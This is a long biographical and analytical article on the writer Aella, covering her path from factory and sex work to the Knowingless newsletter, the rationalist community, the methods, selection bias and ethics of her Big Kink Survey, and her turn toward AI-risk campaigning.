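# Aella: Knowingless blogger, independent survey researcher and AI-risk campaigner

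## From factory work to Knowingless and the rationalist community

Aella is the pseudonym of an American writer and independent survey researcher. She publishes Knowingless, which began as a blog and is now a Substack newsletter. For years she earned her living from sex work, and she has written at length about its economics. She belongs to the rationalist community, a network that grew out of blogs and whose members try to reason better and often worry about artificial intelligence. In September 2026 Knowingless had more than 146,000 subscribers, and about 255,600 accounts followed her on X, formerly Twitter. The encyclopedia entry *Aella (writer)* lists 124,900 subscribers and 243,200 followers for July 2025, so in fourteen months the newsletter grew by about 17% and the X account by about 5%.

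People who follow the debate about AI risk are most likely to come across Aella's name through Plz Don't Kill Us (PDKU), a month-long bootcamp for makers of short videos that she and Ronny Fernandez started in Berkeley, California, in July 2026. According to *Plz Don't Kill Us*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, nearly 60 creators moved there for it, many of them beginners. Aella had no background in AI research, but she brought a large audience built over more than a decade of working online.

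### From the assembly line to Substack

Nearly everything on record about her early working life comes from her own interviews. The fullest account is *Aella*, a podcast interview by Ben Yeoh (2021). She left home at 17, started college and ran out of money within about a semester. She was going hungry and applying for any job she could find when a factory hired her to assemble electrical components for $10 an hour, slightly above the minimum wage. Wolfe, in *Meet Aella*, a 2022 profile for the libertarian magazine Reason, adds that she got up at 4:30 in the morning and often worked 54 hours a week in a building without windows. The parts moved around the factory on padded trays. In spare seconds she scratched messages into the pads, which other workers could read only if they tilted the tray to the light.

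Aella had been taking pictures on the side, and she quit the factory when she found a photography job, but the business then fired her. Her factory coworkers had cheered her on as she left, and she told Yeoh that she could not bear to go back and admit failure. She moved to Boise, Idaho, vowed never to have a boss again, and tried to sell product photography while living off savings and sleeping on a friend's couch. In 2012 a friend suggested webcam work, performing live on video for viewers who tip. She made $60 on her first night. Wolfe's *Aella on Sex Work Economics*, a second Reason interview from 2022, records that this took four hours, so she earned $15 an hour, 50% more than the factory paid. It mattered more to Aella that, for the first time, working harder visibly produced more.

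Aella began posting on OnlyFans, the subscription site where creators put photos and videos behind a paywall, in March 2020, about eight years after her factory work. Some short biographies wrongly say that OnlyFans drew her out of the factory. In November 2020, Every's *Lessons From Becoming a Top 0.03% OnlyFans Creator, with Aella* (2020) said she had spent more than eight years in various forms of sex work, and the podcast directory Podchaser lists an interview whose notes say she started on OnlyFans "earlier this year". The confusion may come from Wolfe's profile, which mentions the factory and her OnlyFans success close together but doesn't claim that one led to the other.

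In 2013, a year into webcam work, she published her first article on the Friendly Atheist blog of the religion website Patheos. It described her strict Christian upbringing and how she left the faith. She later told Yeoh that one thing that had unsettled her was realising that Muslim children were growing up much as she had and felt just as certain, so she needed a reason other than her own certainty to think her religion was true.

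She later worked as a data analyst for a cryptocurrency startup and had a company that sold a deck of cards printed with awkward questions. The project was called Askhole, according to the show notes for *Enlightenment and Sex Work (with Aella)* (Greenberg, 2020). By the time of the Yeoh interview, the cards had sold out and she was giving the questions away as a download.

She then joined OnlyFans while it was growing quickly. The site's chief executive said in May 2020 that it was gaining about 200,000 users a day, and press reports that year put the number of creators at around 450,000. By that count, the "top 0.03%" in Every's title would place her among the top 135 or so. Wolfe reports that she earned over $100,000 in some months. She also ran a private chat group for women who worked on the site and surveyed almost 400 of them about their incomes, an early example of the survey work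 that later became the main part of her career.

She has also worked as an escort, and told Wolfe how that differs from webcam work. Men in a webcam room can see each other tip, so they compete, and as much as 80% of a performer's income may come from two of them. Those two can then make demands, which exposes the performer to emotional abuse. An escort's clients never see each other, so they don't try to outbid one another, and the income comes from many more people.

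Her move into research took about a year. In November 2021 she told Yeoh that she dreamed of being paid for research and was looking for funding. Wolfe's second interview, from March 2022, describes her as doing data science full time. That may overstate it a little, since the other *Reason* piece from that spring describes her as still taking escort appointments. In July 2022 the notes to a psychology podcast, *Freelance Kinkology (with Aella)* (2022), mentioned her funded project on sexual fetishes. In November 2024 she wrote on X that most of her income now came from Substack and that she kept forgetting to advertise her OnlyFans page.

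### What Knowingless publishes

The exact start date of Knowingless is unclear, but its posts go back at least to September 2018. In December 2020, Greenberg directed listeners to it as Aella's website. The blog includes social analysis, advice for sex workers, writing about psychedelic drugs, and short stories.

Her guide to webcam work, *Maximizing Your Slut Impact*, is typical of her practical writing. It is for people who intend to work full time, which she defines as at least 20 hours a week live on camera, and it includes a formula for estimating hourly earnings after about six months. Readers rate their business sense from 1 to 10, taking into account salesmanship, general intelligence and the capacity for emotional labour. They double that score and add the number of hours they plan to work each week, so someone who scores 6 and plans 25 hours gets 37. A point of business sense therefore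 counts for as much as two more hours a week. Readers then scale the total according to a rating for looks. She warns that the result is extremely general and that chance can make it wrong.

Aella has also interviewed people who say they have reached spiritual enlightenment. She had had strong experiences while taking psychedelics and went to well-known meditators to make sense of them. One monk told her that another, very famous teacher had no idea how meditation progresses. The disagreement interested her more than the doctrine did, and she began interviewing people mainly to find out where they contradicted each other. She avoided the existing literature so that any patterns she noticed would be her own. This keeps her from simply finding what tradition told her to expect, but it also gives her less to check her patterns against.

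Other posts concern her surveys, among them one in which Aella (2022) defended her samples and got both thanks and sharp objections from readers.

### The rationalist community

The rationalist community formed around a few blogs in the late 2000s, and its main online forum is LessWrong, which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Members study how human judgment goes wrong and try to correct for it. They assign probabilities to their beliefs, bet on them, and are supposed to change their minds in public when the evidence changes. Many came to think early on that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, an outcome known informally as AI doom. The community has a strong physical base in Berkeley, including Lighthaven, a converted hotel that Transformer describes as the community's default conference centre and clubhouse.

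Aella found the rationalist community through LessWrong articles that, she told Yeoh, someone kept sending her. She put off reading them, but once she opened one, she kept following links to others. By her own account, she joined the community in 2015. Her theory about why it suited her was that many rationalists used to be religious. She had once found gay people disgusting and took her disgust for moral knowledge. When she decided she had been wrong, she stopped trusting disgust in other cases too, and began testing it with hypothetical questions, changing one detail of a situation to see whether her reaction persisted.

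She gave Yeoh an example of what the community taught her. At a time when she was, in her words, tribal and anti-feminist, she asked a rationalist whether they were a feminist, to find out if they were an ally. The rationalist said it depended on what she meant by the word, but that if she named a concrete position, they would say whether they supported it. Rationalists sum this up in the slogan "the map is not the territory", meaning that a word is only a label for some part of the world, and two people can argue over the label while agreeing about what it describes. She took the same approach to the enlightenment interviews, where she cared about the experiences people described and not about whether they counted as enlightenment.

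### "Frame Control" and its critics

LessWrong readers later demanded the same kind of concrete claims from Aella herself. In *Frame Control*, a Knowingless essay she also posted on the forum, Aella tried to name a kind of manipulation that its victims struggle to describe. The essay drew more than 280 comments.

In the essay, a frame is the whole set of mostly unspoken assumptions a person lives by, including their values, identity and ideas of what is normal. People try to shift each other's frames all the time by arguing, recommending things, offering rescue or threatening to withdraw respect. Aella does not object much to any of this, because the target can see it happening. She uses the term "frame control" for cases where the target adopts someone else's assumptions without noticing and comes to doubt their own perceptions.

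She argues that it works through remarks that are each harmless on their own. In one example, a student points out a teacher's mistake, and the teacher asks what about the student made them want to point it out. The group spends the rest of the discussion on the student instead of the mistake. She also describes "finger-trap beliefs", which get harder to escape when someone resists them. If a group has taught its members that critics are just afraid of its power, a member who starts to doubt the leader will mistake the doubt for fear. A third device is to present pain as proof of growth, so that members treat pain that should make them leave as a reason to stay.

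Two further pieces of advice make the essay contentious. Aella tells readers to ignore intent and look only at effects. She argues that people who control frames often sincerely believe they mean well, and that sympathy for their good intentions keeps others under their control. She also recommends cutting such people off entirely, which she says she would not do over any other human flaw. She lists sixteen warning signs and five reassuring ones, and admits that the advice is dangerous and that readers could use it to attack others.

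Commenters mainly objected that the concept conflates abuse with ordinary disagreeableness. Her first warning sign is that a person never shows vulnerability in conversation, for example by laughing nervously or signaling a willingness to be persuaded. Her first reassuring sign is that a person gives others power over them. Several commenters replied that showing vulnerability and giving others power are signs of submission. Someone who yields to evidence but not to social pressure would fail the test, and the commenter Said Achmiz argued that such stubborn people are a group's best protection against the abuse she describes. Another commenter complained that the essay had no core claim that a reader could check by asking what the world would look like if it were false.

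Aella partly accepted the second complaint. She agreed that a version with checkable claims would be better, but said she had to choose between writing vaguely about something elusive and not writing about it at all. She rejected the first complaint, saying she had met plenty of accomplished people who are not at all submissive and still make the small moves that show vulnerability, and she gave Yudkowsky as an example. In her view, the sign is subtler than her critics thought. A reader using the checklist still has to tell a controlling person from a merely unbending one, and the instruction to disregard intent removes one of the few ways to do so.

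A later LessWrong post, *Tabooing "Frame Control"*, called the phrase loaded and easy to weaponize, but held that it referred to something important. It proposed to "taboo" the term, the rationalist practice of banning a disputed word and describing the thing without it.

### Manifest 2023 and effective altruism

She has also taken part in the community in person. In September 2023 she led a live polling session at Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley. The conference centres on prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a running estimate of its probability. The format suited both her and the audience. She had told Yeoh that when a question about people came up in conversation, she could put it to her Twitter followers and get a quick answer, and that she found it odd that others did not do the same.

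Effective altruism is a separate movement, though it shares many members with the rationalists. It uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its causes include funding global health charities, improving the treatment of farm animals and reducing AI risk. Aella has much weaker ties to it than to the rationalists. She told Yeoh that she supported effective altruism in general and thought it was doing a good thing for the world, but she said no when he asked whether she considered herself an effective altruist. She found them "a little too uptight", people who wear suits and try to look nice, though she allowed that this might be uncharitable. She had been a vegetarian for two years, a common choice in the movement, but had given it up. All of this comes from a single exchange in 2021, and her views may have changed since. Her ties to the rationalists are better documented,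 through her own word, the essay on LessWrong, the session at Manifest and, since July 2026, a bootcamp in Berkeley.

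## How the surveys grew and how they work

Aella had polled her audiences since her webcam years, and at Manifest she did it live on stage. She told Freddie Sayers in an interview for UnHerd (2020) that when she first built an audience for her webcam work, she noticed that viewers would answer her questions. She began running surveys, ended up with more data than she could handle, and learned some basic statistics. By the time of the interview, she was growing her audience to get better samples. She added that this "only really works for men", presumably because men made up most of her following.

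### Polls on X

The account she polls from started as a porn account. She made it her general account after leaving sex work for a couple of years to work in cryptocurrency. It had about 65,000 followers in December 2020 and four times as many in September 2026.

A poll on X is a single question with up to four possible answers. Followers vote with a tap, and whoever posted the poll sees each answer's share of the vote. A poll costs nothing to run, and the answers come in within hours. But X does not show who voted for what, so a researcher cannot link a person's answers across polls. Suppose 40% of voters in one poll are religious and 30% of voters in another are unhappy. Even if the same people voted in both, the share who are religious and unhappy could be anything from zero to 30%. To find out whether religious people are unhappier, a researcher needs each person's answers to both questions.

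A poll with four answers has room for only one comparison between groups. It can offer "man, yes", "man, no", "woman, yes" and "woman, no", but splitting each group again by age would take eight answers. A questionnaire avoids this problem because each person's answers go into one row of a table. An analyst can then compare any two columns, including pairs nobody thought of comparing when writing the questions.

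### The OnlyFans earnings survey

Her 2020 survey of women working on OnlyFans asked about their incomes, and she looked for factors that went with higher earnings. She told UnHerd that it had about 375 respondents and was not fully representative. She found that most creators made their content alone. She also said that a third of the sex workers in her survey were married, and offered this as evidence that sex work harms a woman's marriage prospects less than many people think. With 375 respondents, sampling error alone gives that figure a margin of about five percentage points either way.

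Incomes on the site are extremely unequal. Aella, whose best month brought in $103,000, says most creators earn less than $1,000 a month. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer will earn. If 99 women earn $500 each and one earns $100,000, the average is $1,495, about three times what almost all of them make.

The inequality also limits what a survey of this size can explain. The interview transcript puts Aella in the top 0.3% of creators in her best month, but Every's headline gives 0.03%. A random sample of 375 would contain about one person from the top 0.3%, and probably nobody from the top 0.03%. Unless high earners were much more likely to respond, the survey could show what separates a poor income from a decent one, but little about what produces $100,000 a month. From her own experience, Aella thought the best performers succeeded by building a relationship with their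 audience, while beginners assumed that men only wanted sex and sold them that.

### Building the Big Kink Survey

Sexual interests are harder to survey than incomes because many of them are rare. If one person in 1,000 has an interest, a survey of 10,000 will include about ten people who have it, too few to compare men with women, while a survey of 970,000 will include about 970.

Aella's surveys used to get about 10,000 responses and later got hundreds of thousands. In an essay quoted in *Aella, an independent researcher designs a giant survey about kinks* (2023), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, she attributed the increase to survey design that had become better at "seducing people into taking them".

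The Big Kink Survey, her online questionnaire on sexual interests, is the largest of these. Because it takes unpaid respondents around 40 minutes, it offers a "freakiness" score as a reward for finishing. A MetaFilter commenter who sat on a research ethics committee joked about making the committee debate whether telling people if they were kinkier than SpongeBob was appropriate compensation. If 970,000 people each spent 40 minutes on the survey, they spent almost 650,000 hours in total. Paying them the $10 an hour that Aella once earned in the factory would have cost about $6.5 million.

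The survey went viral, and anyone who came across it could take it. The respondents were therefore a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach or volunteered rather than people drawn from a list. The survey spread well beyond the male audience Aella had described in 2020. Its respondents were disproportionately young, female, liberal, and transgender or non-binary, according to Knowing Less' *Big Kink Survey representative subsample* (2026), the archive entry for the public version of the data.

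In March 2022 Wolfe noted that Aella's research emphasized fetishes. The July 2022 notes to *Freelance Kinkology (with Aella)* mention her funding but do not name the funder. In February 2025 the journalist Helen Lewis reported in The Atlantic that more than 700,000 people had responded to her survey. Aella gave the total as 970,000 a year later, and a news headline in April 2026 put it at one million.

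### Learning to handle the data

A survey with hundreds of questions and hundreds of thousands of respondents fills tens of millions of cells, more than Google Sheets can hold. In 2021 Aella "begrudgingly" learned to program in Python, a language common among data analysts. She had been homeschooled and had no degree, so she got people who knew statistics to explain correlation, factor analysis and p-hacking (trying one analysis after another until something looks significant).

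She took many of her rules from watching rationalists criticize other people's studies. In the essay she resolved to report null results and results that contradicted her, to keep her analysis separate from her interpretation, and not to try new ways of cutting the data just because the first had disappointed her. She also preferred odds ratios to p-values where she could use them.

That last choice matters in surveys this large. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as big as the one observed if there were really no difference. With enough respondents, even a trivial difference gets a tiny p-value. If 50% of 100,000 men and 51% of 100,000 women answer yes to a question, the p-value is below one in 100,000, although the two groups are practically the same. An odds ratio measures the size of the gap. It divides one group's odds (the number who say yes divided by the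 number who say no) by the other's. In this example it is 1.04, where 1 would mean no difference.

A long questionnaire also lets her catch and remove bad answers, which she can't do in a poll on X. She dropped people who admitted to answering dishonestly, finished far too fast, or answered in extreme patterns, such as marking yes to everything. She also dropped people who contradicted themselves, such as by reporting strong interest in a fetish in one answer and none in another, and everyone who gave their age as 69, presumably because so many of them were joking.

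### Asking about birth control

The survey's extra questions let Aella study topics such as hormonal birth control. *Birth Control Myths Vs Data* tests three claims she had heard from women: that it causes depression, lowers sex drive and makes women less attracted to men. She had added a question about birth control to the Big Kink Survey late, so only about 47,800 cis women had answered it when the survey's total was around 850,000.

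Comparing women who used hormonal birth control with those who didn't could mislead. For example, women in relationships have more reason to use it, and being in a relationship may itself affect mood and desire. Aella therefore kept only women aged 18 to 26 who were in a relationship, were not gay, and lived in the United States, Canada or western Europe. That left about 9,300, or 19% of those who had answered. A poll on X allows only four answers, so she would have had to fit all of these conditions into them.

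The narrower comparison removes the most obvious distortions, but women who felt worse on hormonal birth control may have stopped taking it. They would then count as non-users, and the remaining users would look healthier than a typical woman who starts. Adding more respondents would not fix this. To measure the effect of starting, a researcher would have to follow the same women over time.

### What the answers show

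Aella's best-known general finding is that people who have one fetish are likely to have certain others. Big Think's *The Tree of Kink* reports that other studies support this. She looks for these clusters using factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying dimension. If the answers to twenty questions rise and fall together, a few of them will predict the rest fairly well.

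Aella has simplified her charts of how popular and how taboo different fetishes are. An earlier version showed about 300 fetishes and counted anyone with even a little interest. In *fetish tabooness and popularity v3*, she found that too complicated, so she used factor analysis to pick the most predictive items and then narrowed the selection by eye. An item's absence from the newer chart therefore doesn't mean that few people are interested in it, since a similar item may have predicted other answers better.

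The data also show a large difference between the sexes over dominance and submission. One reader analysed a question about bondage in the public file and found that males made up 80% of those who preferred the other person to be tied up, but only 25% of those who preferred to be tied up themselves. The odds of a respondent being male were 4 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 3 in the second, an odds ratio of 12. That is a very large gap, and having too many women in the sample would not by itself create it, because an odds ratio does not depend on how many of each sex took part. The reader didn't report how many of the roughly 15,000 people in the file had answered the question, and the figures don't show how common either preference is in the population.

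### The public dataset

In *Aella, an independent researcher designs a giant survey about kinks*, one commenter said that researchers had a mixed record of handling kink communities' data, including careless anonymisation. A second agreed, based on experience of other communities, and pointed out that university researchers have to satisfy an ethics board, whereas only Aella's own precautions protected her data and nobody could penalise her for misusing it. A commenter with ethics committee experience said they would never approve the survey as described. Another was more sympathetic to independent research in general but agreed that ethics was extremely important.

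Aella released a version of the data on 12 February 2026 through Zenodo, an open research archive hosted by CERN. She wrote in *Here's my Big Kink Survey dataset, raw* that the release had taken a while because she wanted to be sure nobody could identify the respondents. She left out 98.4% of the responses and chose the remaining 15,000 or so to roughly match the population's mix of age, gender, politics and a few other characteristics. She then removed more than half of the demographic information, merged many answers into broader categories and deleted some details about very extreme fetishes.

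Aella also altered the remaining data. Knowing Less describes several rounds of swapping demographic details between similar respondents and adding random changes across the whole file. She has kept the exact method secret because knowing it would help someone undo the changes. She says anyone who thinks they recognise a person in the file is almost certainly wrong.

The file covers only people aged 14 to 32 in the United States, Canada and Europe. Aella told a reader that she had far fewer older respondents and could not balance them properly while keeping them anonymous. She was also more confident about what a representative political mix looks like in Western countries than in, say, India. The file includes minors, for whom university ethics boards normally require additional safeguards.

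Another reader suggested publishing far more rows along with weights, numbers that make each answer from an overrepresented group count for less. Aella already uses weights on the survey's website, but she replied that publishing them with the raw data would still expose the raw data. Her method leaves most of the sample out of the public file to protect privacy. Simple percentages in that file are also probably closer to the truth than those in the full dataset she normally works with.

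The random changes affected correlations more. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two answers move together. Aella warned that correlations in the file are about 25% weaker than the originals, with nearly all reduced by 15% to 30%. She said a correlation of 0.5 in the file was probably about 0.62 before the changes. Her arithmetic is slightly off, because 0.62 is about 25% more than 0.5, whereas a correlation that fell 25% to 0.5 started at 0.67. Her 15% to 30% range puts the original between 0.59 and 0.71.

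Aella also told users to expect some errors in the data. She said she might have flipped a sign while cleaning it, and she suspected that two questions had their answers reversed. She advised that any very counterintuitive result could be an error in the file. One reader soon noticed that a question's five answer levels had become three without any mention in the accompanying notes. Another warned that older people have had more time to accumulate experiences, so any question that counts experiences will partly measure age.

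Aella suggested that people without a background in data analysis load the data file into an AI tool such as Claude Code and ask it questions. One reader built a website for exploring the data. Another, expecting "a flood of posts making spurious claims", urged him to display her warnings prominently. The builder changed the site's wording to follow hers more closely. When a political economist asked for country of origin, which she had removed, Aella said she could probably supply a suitable subset in response to a specific proposal.

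## What can be learned from people who chose to answer

Aella's respondents choose whether to take her surveys. If they differ from people who don't, the results will be inaccurate. Statisticians call this error selection bias, and it is the main objection to her research.

Helen Lewis, who profiled Aella for The Atlantic in February 2025, noted that the respondents skewed white and college-educated and that liberals were overrepresented. Weighting can partly correct for this, because census figures show how many graduates a country has.

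The bias is harder to correct when people take a survey about kinks because they have some. Researchers can't correct for this bias by weighting the responses unless they know how common kinks are, which the survey was meant to measure. The "freakiness" score may make the bias worse, since the people most curious about their score may be those who expect a high one.

### An invented example

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30% of women and 20% of men have some trait, and a survey reaches 1,000 of each. People without the trait answer 10% of the time, and people with it are twice as likely to answer. Then 60 women with the trait and 70 without it answer, so 46% of the women in the survey have it. Among men, 40 with the trait and 80 without it answer, which gives 33%. Both percentages are much too high, but the survey still correctly shows that the trait is more common among women.

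Now suppose only the men with the trait are keener to answer. Of the women who answer, 30 have it and 70 don't, which gives the correct 30%, while the figure for men stays at 33%. The trait now looks slightly more common among men, though it is actually more common among women.

| Who is twice as likely to answer | Women with the trait | Men with the trait | Odds ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
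| Nobody (the true figures) | 30% | 20% | 1.71 |
| Women and men with the trait | 46% | 33% | 1.71 |
| Only men with the trait | 30% | 33% | 0.86 |

If people with the trait are twice as likely to answer as people without it, the odds of having the trait double among respondents. If this is true of both sexes, the odds ratio between them stays the same, but if it is true only of men, the ratio halves. A ratio of 1.71 would then fall to about 0.86, which reverses the difference between the sexes.

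The same arithmetic shows roughly which of Aella's findings are safe. The gap between men and women over who should be tied up had an odds ratio of 12. For selection alone to produce that gap, the distortion among men would have to differ from the distortion among women by a factor of 12, which is hard to believe. But selection could easily produce a gap of a few percentage points.

A bigger sample does not help with any of this. With 700,000 responses, random error is only about 0.1 percentage points either way, but the survey in the example would still give 46% instead of 30%. A random sample of 1,000 women would usually give a figure within three points of the truth. In a sample as large as Aella's, even a false gap of three points would be statistically significant.

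A survey can be conducted online and still use a representative sample. MPR News' *New survey on sex in US, biggest since 1994* (2010) describes a national survey that, unlike Aella's, first selected a nationally representative sample. The researchers then interviewed those people online, giving free internet access to anyone who lacked it. Some of those selected will still have refused, but nobody could join just by finding the survey and wanting to take it.

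### Aella's defence

Aella answered her critics in 2022 with *You don't need a perfectly random sample for useful data, jfc*. Her main argument is that bad data is still better than none. She imagines someone who thinks it equally likely that most clowns prefer pie and that most prefer something else. If nine out of ten clowns in an internet survey then choose pie, she says, this person might raise the probability that most clowns prefer pie to 60%.

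That is a cautious update. If "most" means 60% of clowns and the ten were a random sample, the result would be about 26 times as likely in the pie world, and the probability should rise to 96%. By moving only to 60%, she treats the result as 1.5 times as likely, so she has already discounted it heavily for the poor sample.

The invented example supports the argument only in part. Someone who knows nothing about who responds should still lean a little towards what the survey shows, since only a particular kind of uneven response can reverse a difference. But these small shifts in belief don't add up as she suggests when she compares studies to stones thrown into buckets and weighed against each other. If men with the trait are always keener to answer, ten such surveys will share the same bias, and someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will become confident of something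 false.

Her better argument is that she records where on the internet people came from and compares their answers. In 2022 she found that sources differed mostly in age and gender. She also says that her own followers answer most, though not all, of her questions much as other people do, which matters because critics often assume that she is only studying her fans. For a later chart of fetishes, Aella compared her followers with people who had arrived from TikTok and people she had paid through Positly, a service that supplies survey takers. The gap between men's and women's interests appeared in all three groups but was larger among her followers. Her following therefore does distort the comparison between the sexes, but here it exaggerates a difference instead of reversing one.

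The check can miss a bias that all the sources share. If men with some trait are keener to answer wherever they see the link, then Reddit, TikTok and her followers will give similar but wrong results. The paid group is the most useful, because money gives people a reason to take part that has little to do with the subject.

Aella also defends her polls on X, though she calls them loose and uses them mostly to find things worth studying properly. From early 2020 she asked her followers every few months how severe they expected Covid to be, and their predictions grew steadily more pessimistic. Her followers don't represent the public, but the trend can still be real if they are unrepresentative in the same way each time. She also tests for joke answers by posting maths problems that range from very easy to slightly hard.

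Aella called herself "more of a data hobbyist" than a data scientist and said she had only a light or poor understanding of factor analysis, regression and controlling for variables. She rated her survey design much higher, and said she regularly read terrible academic questionnaires.

### Scott Alexander on levels and correlations

In December 2022 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one of the rationalist community's best-known writers, took her side in the Astral Codex Ten post *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life*. He points out that professional scientists often study first-year psychology students at their own university, or people who answered a flyer offering $10. As far as he knows, nobody has ever done a psychology study on a truly representative sample of the world's population. He thinks it makes no sense to accept such studies and dismiss an internet survey for selection bias.

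More importantly, he argues that how much selection bias matters depends on the question. He calls it disastrous for finding out how many people own a smartphone or oppose abortion, but "fine-ish" for testing whether two things go together. If bananas made people cleverer because of something in potassium, the effect would probably show up in psychology students as well as everyone else.

The invented example supports him almost perfectly when people with the trait are keener to answer regardless of sex, because the percentages are useless but the odds ratio is exact. It doesn't support him when only the men with the trait are keener, because selection then reverses the correlation between being male and having the trait.

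Alexander accepts that a correlation found in one sample can fail in another. At a good college, he suggests, family income might have nothing to do with obesity, because the students are mostly well off and eat in the same cafeteria. Poorer people are more obese within the United States but thinner worldwide. Each of these results is true of its own population, and the mistake is applying it to another. The invented example has only one population, and the survey result is wrong even for that one, because answering depends on sex and the trait together. Alexander's advice to think hard about the mechanism helps here too, but that means thinking about why people answered as well as what might link the two things.

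In practice Aella follows much the same rule. In the post with the fetish chart, she wrote that her data was more trustworthy for comparing fetishes than for showing how common each one is. But comparing two fetishes is reliable only if people with one are about as keen to answer as people with the other.

### Whether the caveats survive

A reader commented under Aella's 2022 post that none of this matters if she drops the caveats when she speaks. The reader said that she constantly went on podcasts and turned her results into broad statements about what men or women prefer, and returned to the caveats only when somebody objected. The comment described this as a motte and bailey, which means making a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. Academics do the same, the reader said, when they run a weak study, add a line about its limitations, and then treat the result as knowledge.

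This objection is harder to answer than the others because it doesn't depend on an error in the statistics. Aella could be right about what can be concluded from her data and still mislead people who hear only the conclusion.

The reader named no episode, however, and the documented cases are mixed. Her 2020 UnHerd interview counts against her because she admitted that her OnlyFans survey was not fully representative, yet still drew a conclusion about marriage prospects from the share of respondents who were married. Selection distorts levels, such as this share, more than other kinds of results, and some of the women may have married before they started sex work.

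Other cases favour her. Her claim in Big Think that fetishes cluster is about how they correlate, not how common they are. In *Dating Roundup #12*, TheZvi quotes her reaction to other people's research on those active in the BDSM scene. She wanted to compare them with people active in some non-sexual scene, because anyone who joins a community may be unusually sociable. The remark shows that she raises such problems in casual conversation as well as in her formal write-ups.

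The clearest example of a dropped caveat comes from an admirer, the web artist Nicky Case. In *Signal Boost Winter 2026*, a set of recommendations, ncase (2026) says that the 970,000 respondents come from the general "normie" population, although Knowing Less' own description of the sample calls it heavily skewed. Case then uses the sample to estimate how common sexual attraction to children is. About 1.3% of respondents reported it, which Case calls "on par" with published estimates, though the estimates in Case's footnote run from 2% to 6%. The footnote suggests that Aella's figure may be lower because so many of her respondents are women, but one of the studies it cites found 2% among women alone, so the share of women can't fully explain the gap with that study. Differences in question wording or in who chose to answer might explain it.

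### What academics have said

Lewis's article in The Atlantic included the views of two established sex researchers. One of them, the psychology professor J. Michael Bailey, criticised what he saw as Aella's casual approach but said that her work was worthwhile, and he praised her willingness to take on controversial subjects. He had no obvious reason to flatter her. According to Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Can Fetish Research Tell Us*, Bailey thinks a particular fetish plays a large part in being transgender, and Aella mostly disagrees.

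Justin Garcia, who directs the Kinsey Institute, compared Aella to Ruth Westheimer, the sex therapist famous for giving advice on radio and television. Lewis compared her to Alfred Kinsey, whose surveys in the 1940s and 1950s founded modern sex research in America. Kinsey is a somewhat awkward precedent, because he too relied on people willing to talk to him. The United States had no nationally representative survey of sexual behaviour until 1991. Lewis thought Aella's surveys offered some of the broadest insights available into sexuality in the 2020s, "despite the limitations of the medium".

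Psychologists had also talked to her directly. In July 2022 the hosts of *Freelance Kinkology (with Aella)* discussed with her the good and bad compromises that come from catering to critics. Such invitations show interest in her work, but not necessarily acceptance of her results. None of the three comments in The Atlantic is a check of a particular finding.

### Research without an ethics board

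The Big Kink Survey had no ethics review. Before a university study begins, an ethics committee checks what the researchers will tell participants, what could harm participants and how the researchers will store the answers, and it can demand changes.

One commenter in *Aella, an independent researcher designs a giant survey about kinks* compared her survey to Tearoom Trade, a notorious 1970 study by the sociologist Laud Humphreys. Humphreys watched men having sex in public toilets, traced some of them through their car number plates, and later interviewed them at home in disguise, under the pretext of a health survey. The commenter argued that psychology has already made the worst mistakes and now trains its researchers to avoid them.

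The comparison is unfair in one way, because Humphreys deceived his subjects and knew who they were, whereas Aella's respondents could see what she was asking and answered anonymously. But the commenter was right that good intentions are a poor substitute for outside review. Aella had already collected the data she released in 2026 when she began trying to disguise it.

Respondents' age is the most serious issue. American research rules exempt many anonymous surveys of adults from full review, but not surveys of children, and Aella's public file starts at age 14. An ethics committee would normally ask for a parent's permission or a good reason to do without it. Requiring permission would change the sample, since few teenagers would ask a parent before answering questions about their sexual interests, and those who did would hardly be typical. Aella decided herself how to balance the protection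 of those teenagers against the quality of the data, a decision a committee would otherwise have made.

### The 2026 reply to academic critics

Aella returned to the argument in 2026 with *Me versus the Entire Field of Fetish Research*, which compares her methods with those of 51 leading academic studies of fetishes. According to ncase, 80% of the studies used convenience samples, and half collected their data online. Only 40% were confirmed to be anonymous, which matters when the questions are embarrassing. 60% recruited from targeted groups, such as the members of a BDSM club or forum, a practice Aella avoids.

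If the figures are right, her samples are not unusually bad for the field. They are probably better than samples gathered by targeted recruitment. As she had already argued in 2022, someone with a rare fetish who takes a general survey is likely to be more typical of people with that fetish than someone who has joined a forum about it.

A targeted sample can still be the right choice for some questions. The peer-reviewed study *Sexual fetishes* recruited 316 people from websites and social media platforms for people with fetishes. This sample could not show how common fetishes are, but the study was about what practising a fetish is like, so it needed only people who had one.

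The reply is weaker as a defence of her percentages, because sex researchers already knew that most studies in the field could not show how common a behaviour is. When *Fifty Shades of Grey* came out, about 30 journalists rang Debby Herbenick, a researcher at the Kinsey Institute, to ask how many people like being tied up or blindfolded. She told Broadly that she had to tell them nobody knew. The existing studies covered college students, people in sex therapy and online BDSM communities, and none could be used to estimate how many Americans did these things. Aella's work is respectable by the field's standards because it matches that literature, but this does not make her percentages more accurate.

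Case argues that trolls cannot have spoiled the data, because her results agree with published research. This agreement is evidence against random joke answers, which would be unlikely to reproduce the published pattern. It is much weaker evidence against selection bias, since four-fifths of the studies in her comparison also used convenience samples and may be biased in the same direction. A stricter test would be to ask a few of her questions of people chosen by researchers, as in the 2009 national survey that MPR News described, and compare the answers.

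## AI risk: from a 2022 essay to a creator bootcamp

On 9 August 2022, Aella published *My attempts to sensemake AI risk*, a Knowingless essay about whether advanced AI will be dangerous. No survey can answer that question, so she, like most people, had to decide whose judgement to trust. She had joined the rationalists seven years earlier, and the essay came almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so her interest in the subject predates most of the public's.

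Aella's surroundings made the question harder, because people who find fears about AI absurd have less reason to join the rationalists or stay among them. Widespread agreement within the group may only reflect who chose to be there, the same selection bias that critics find in her surveys.

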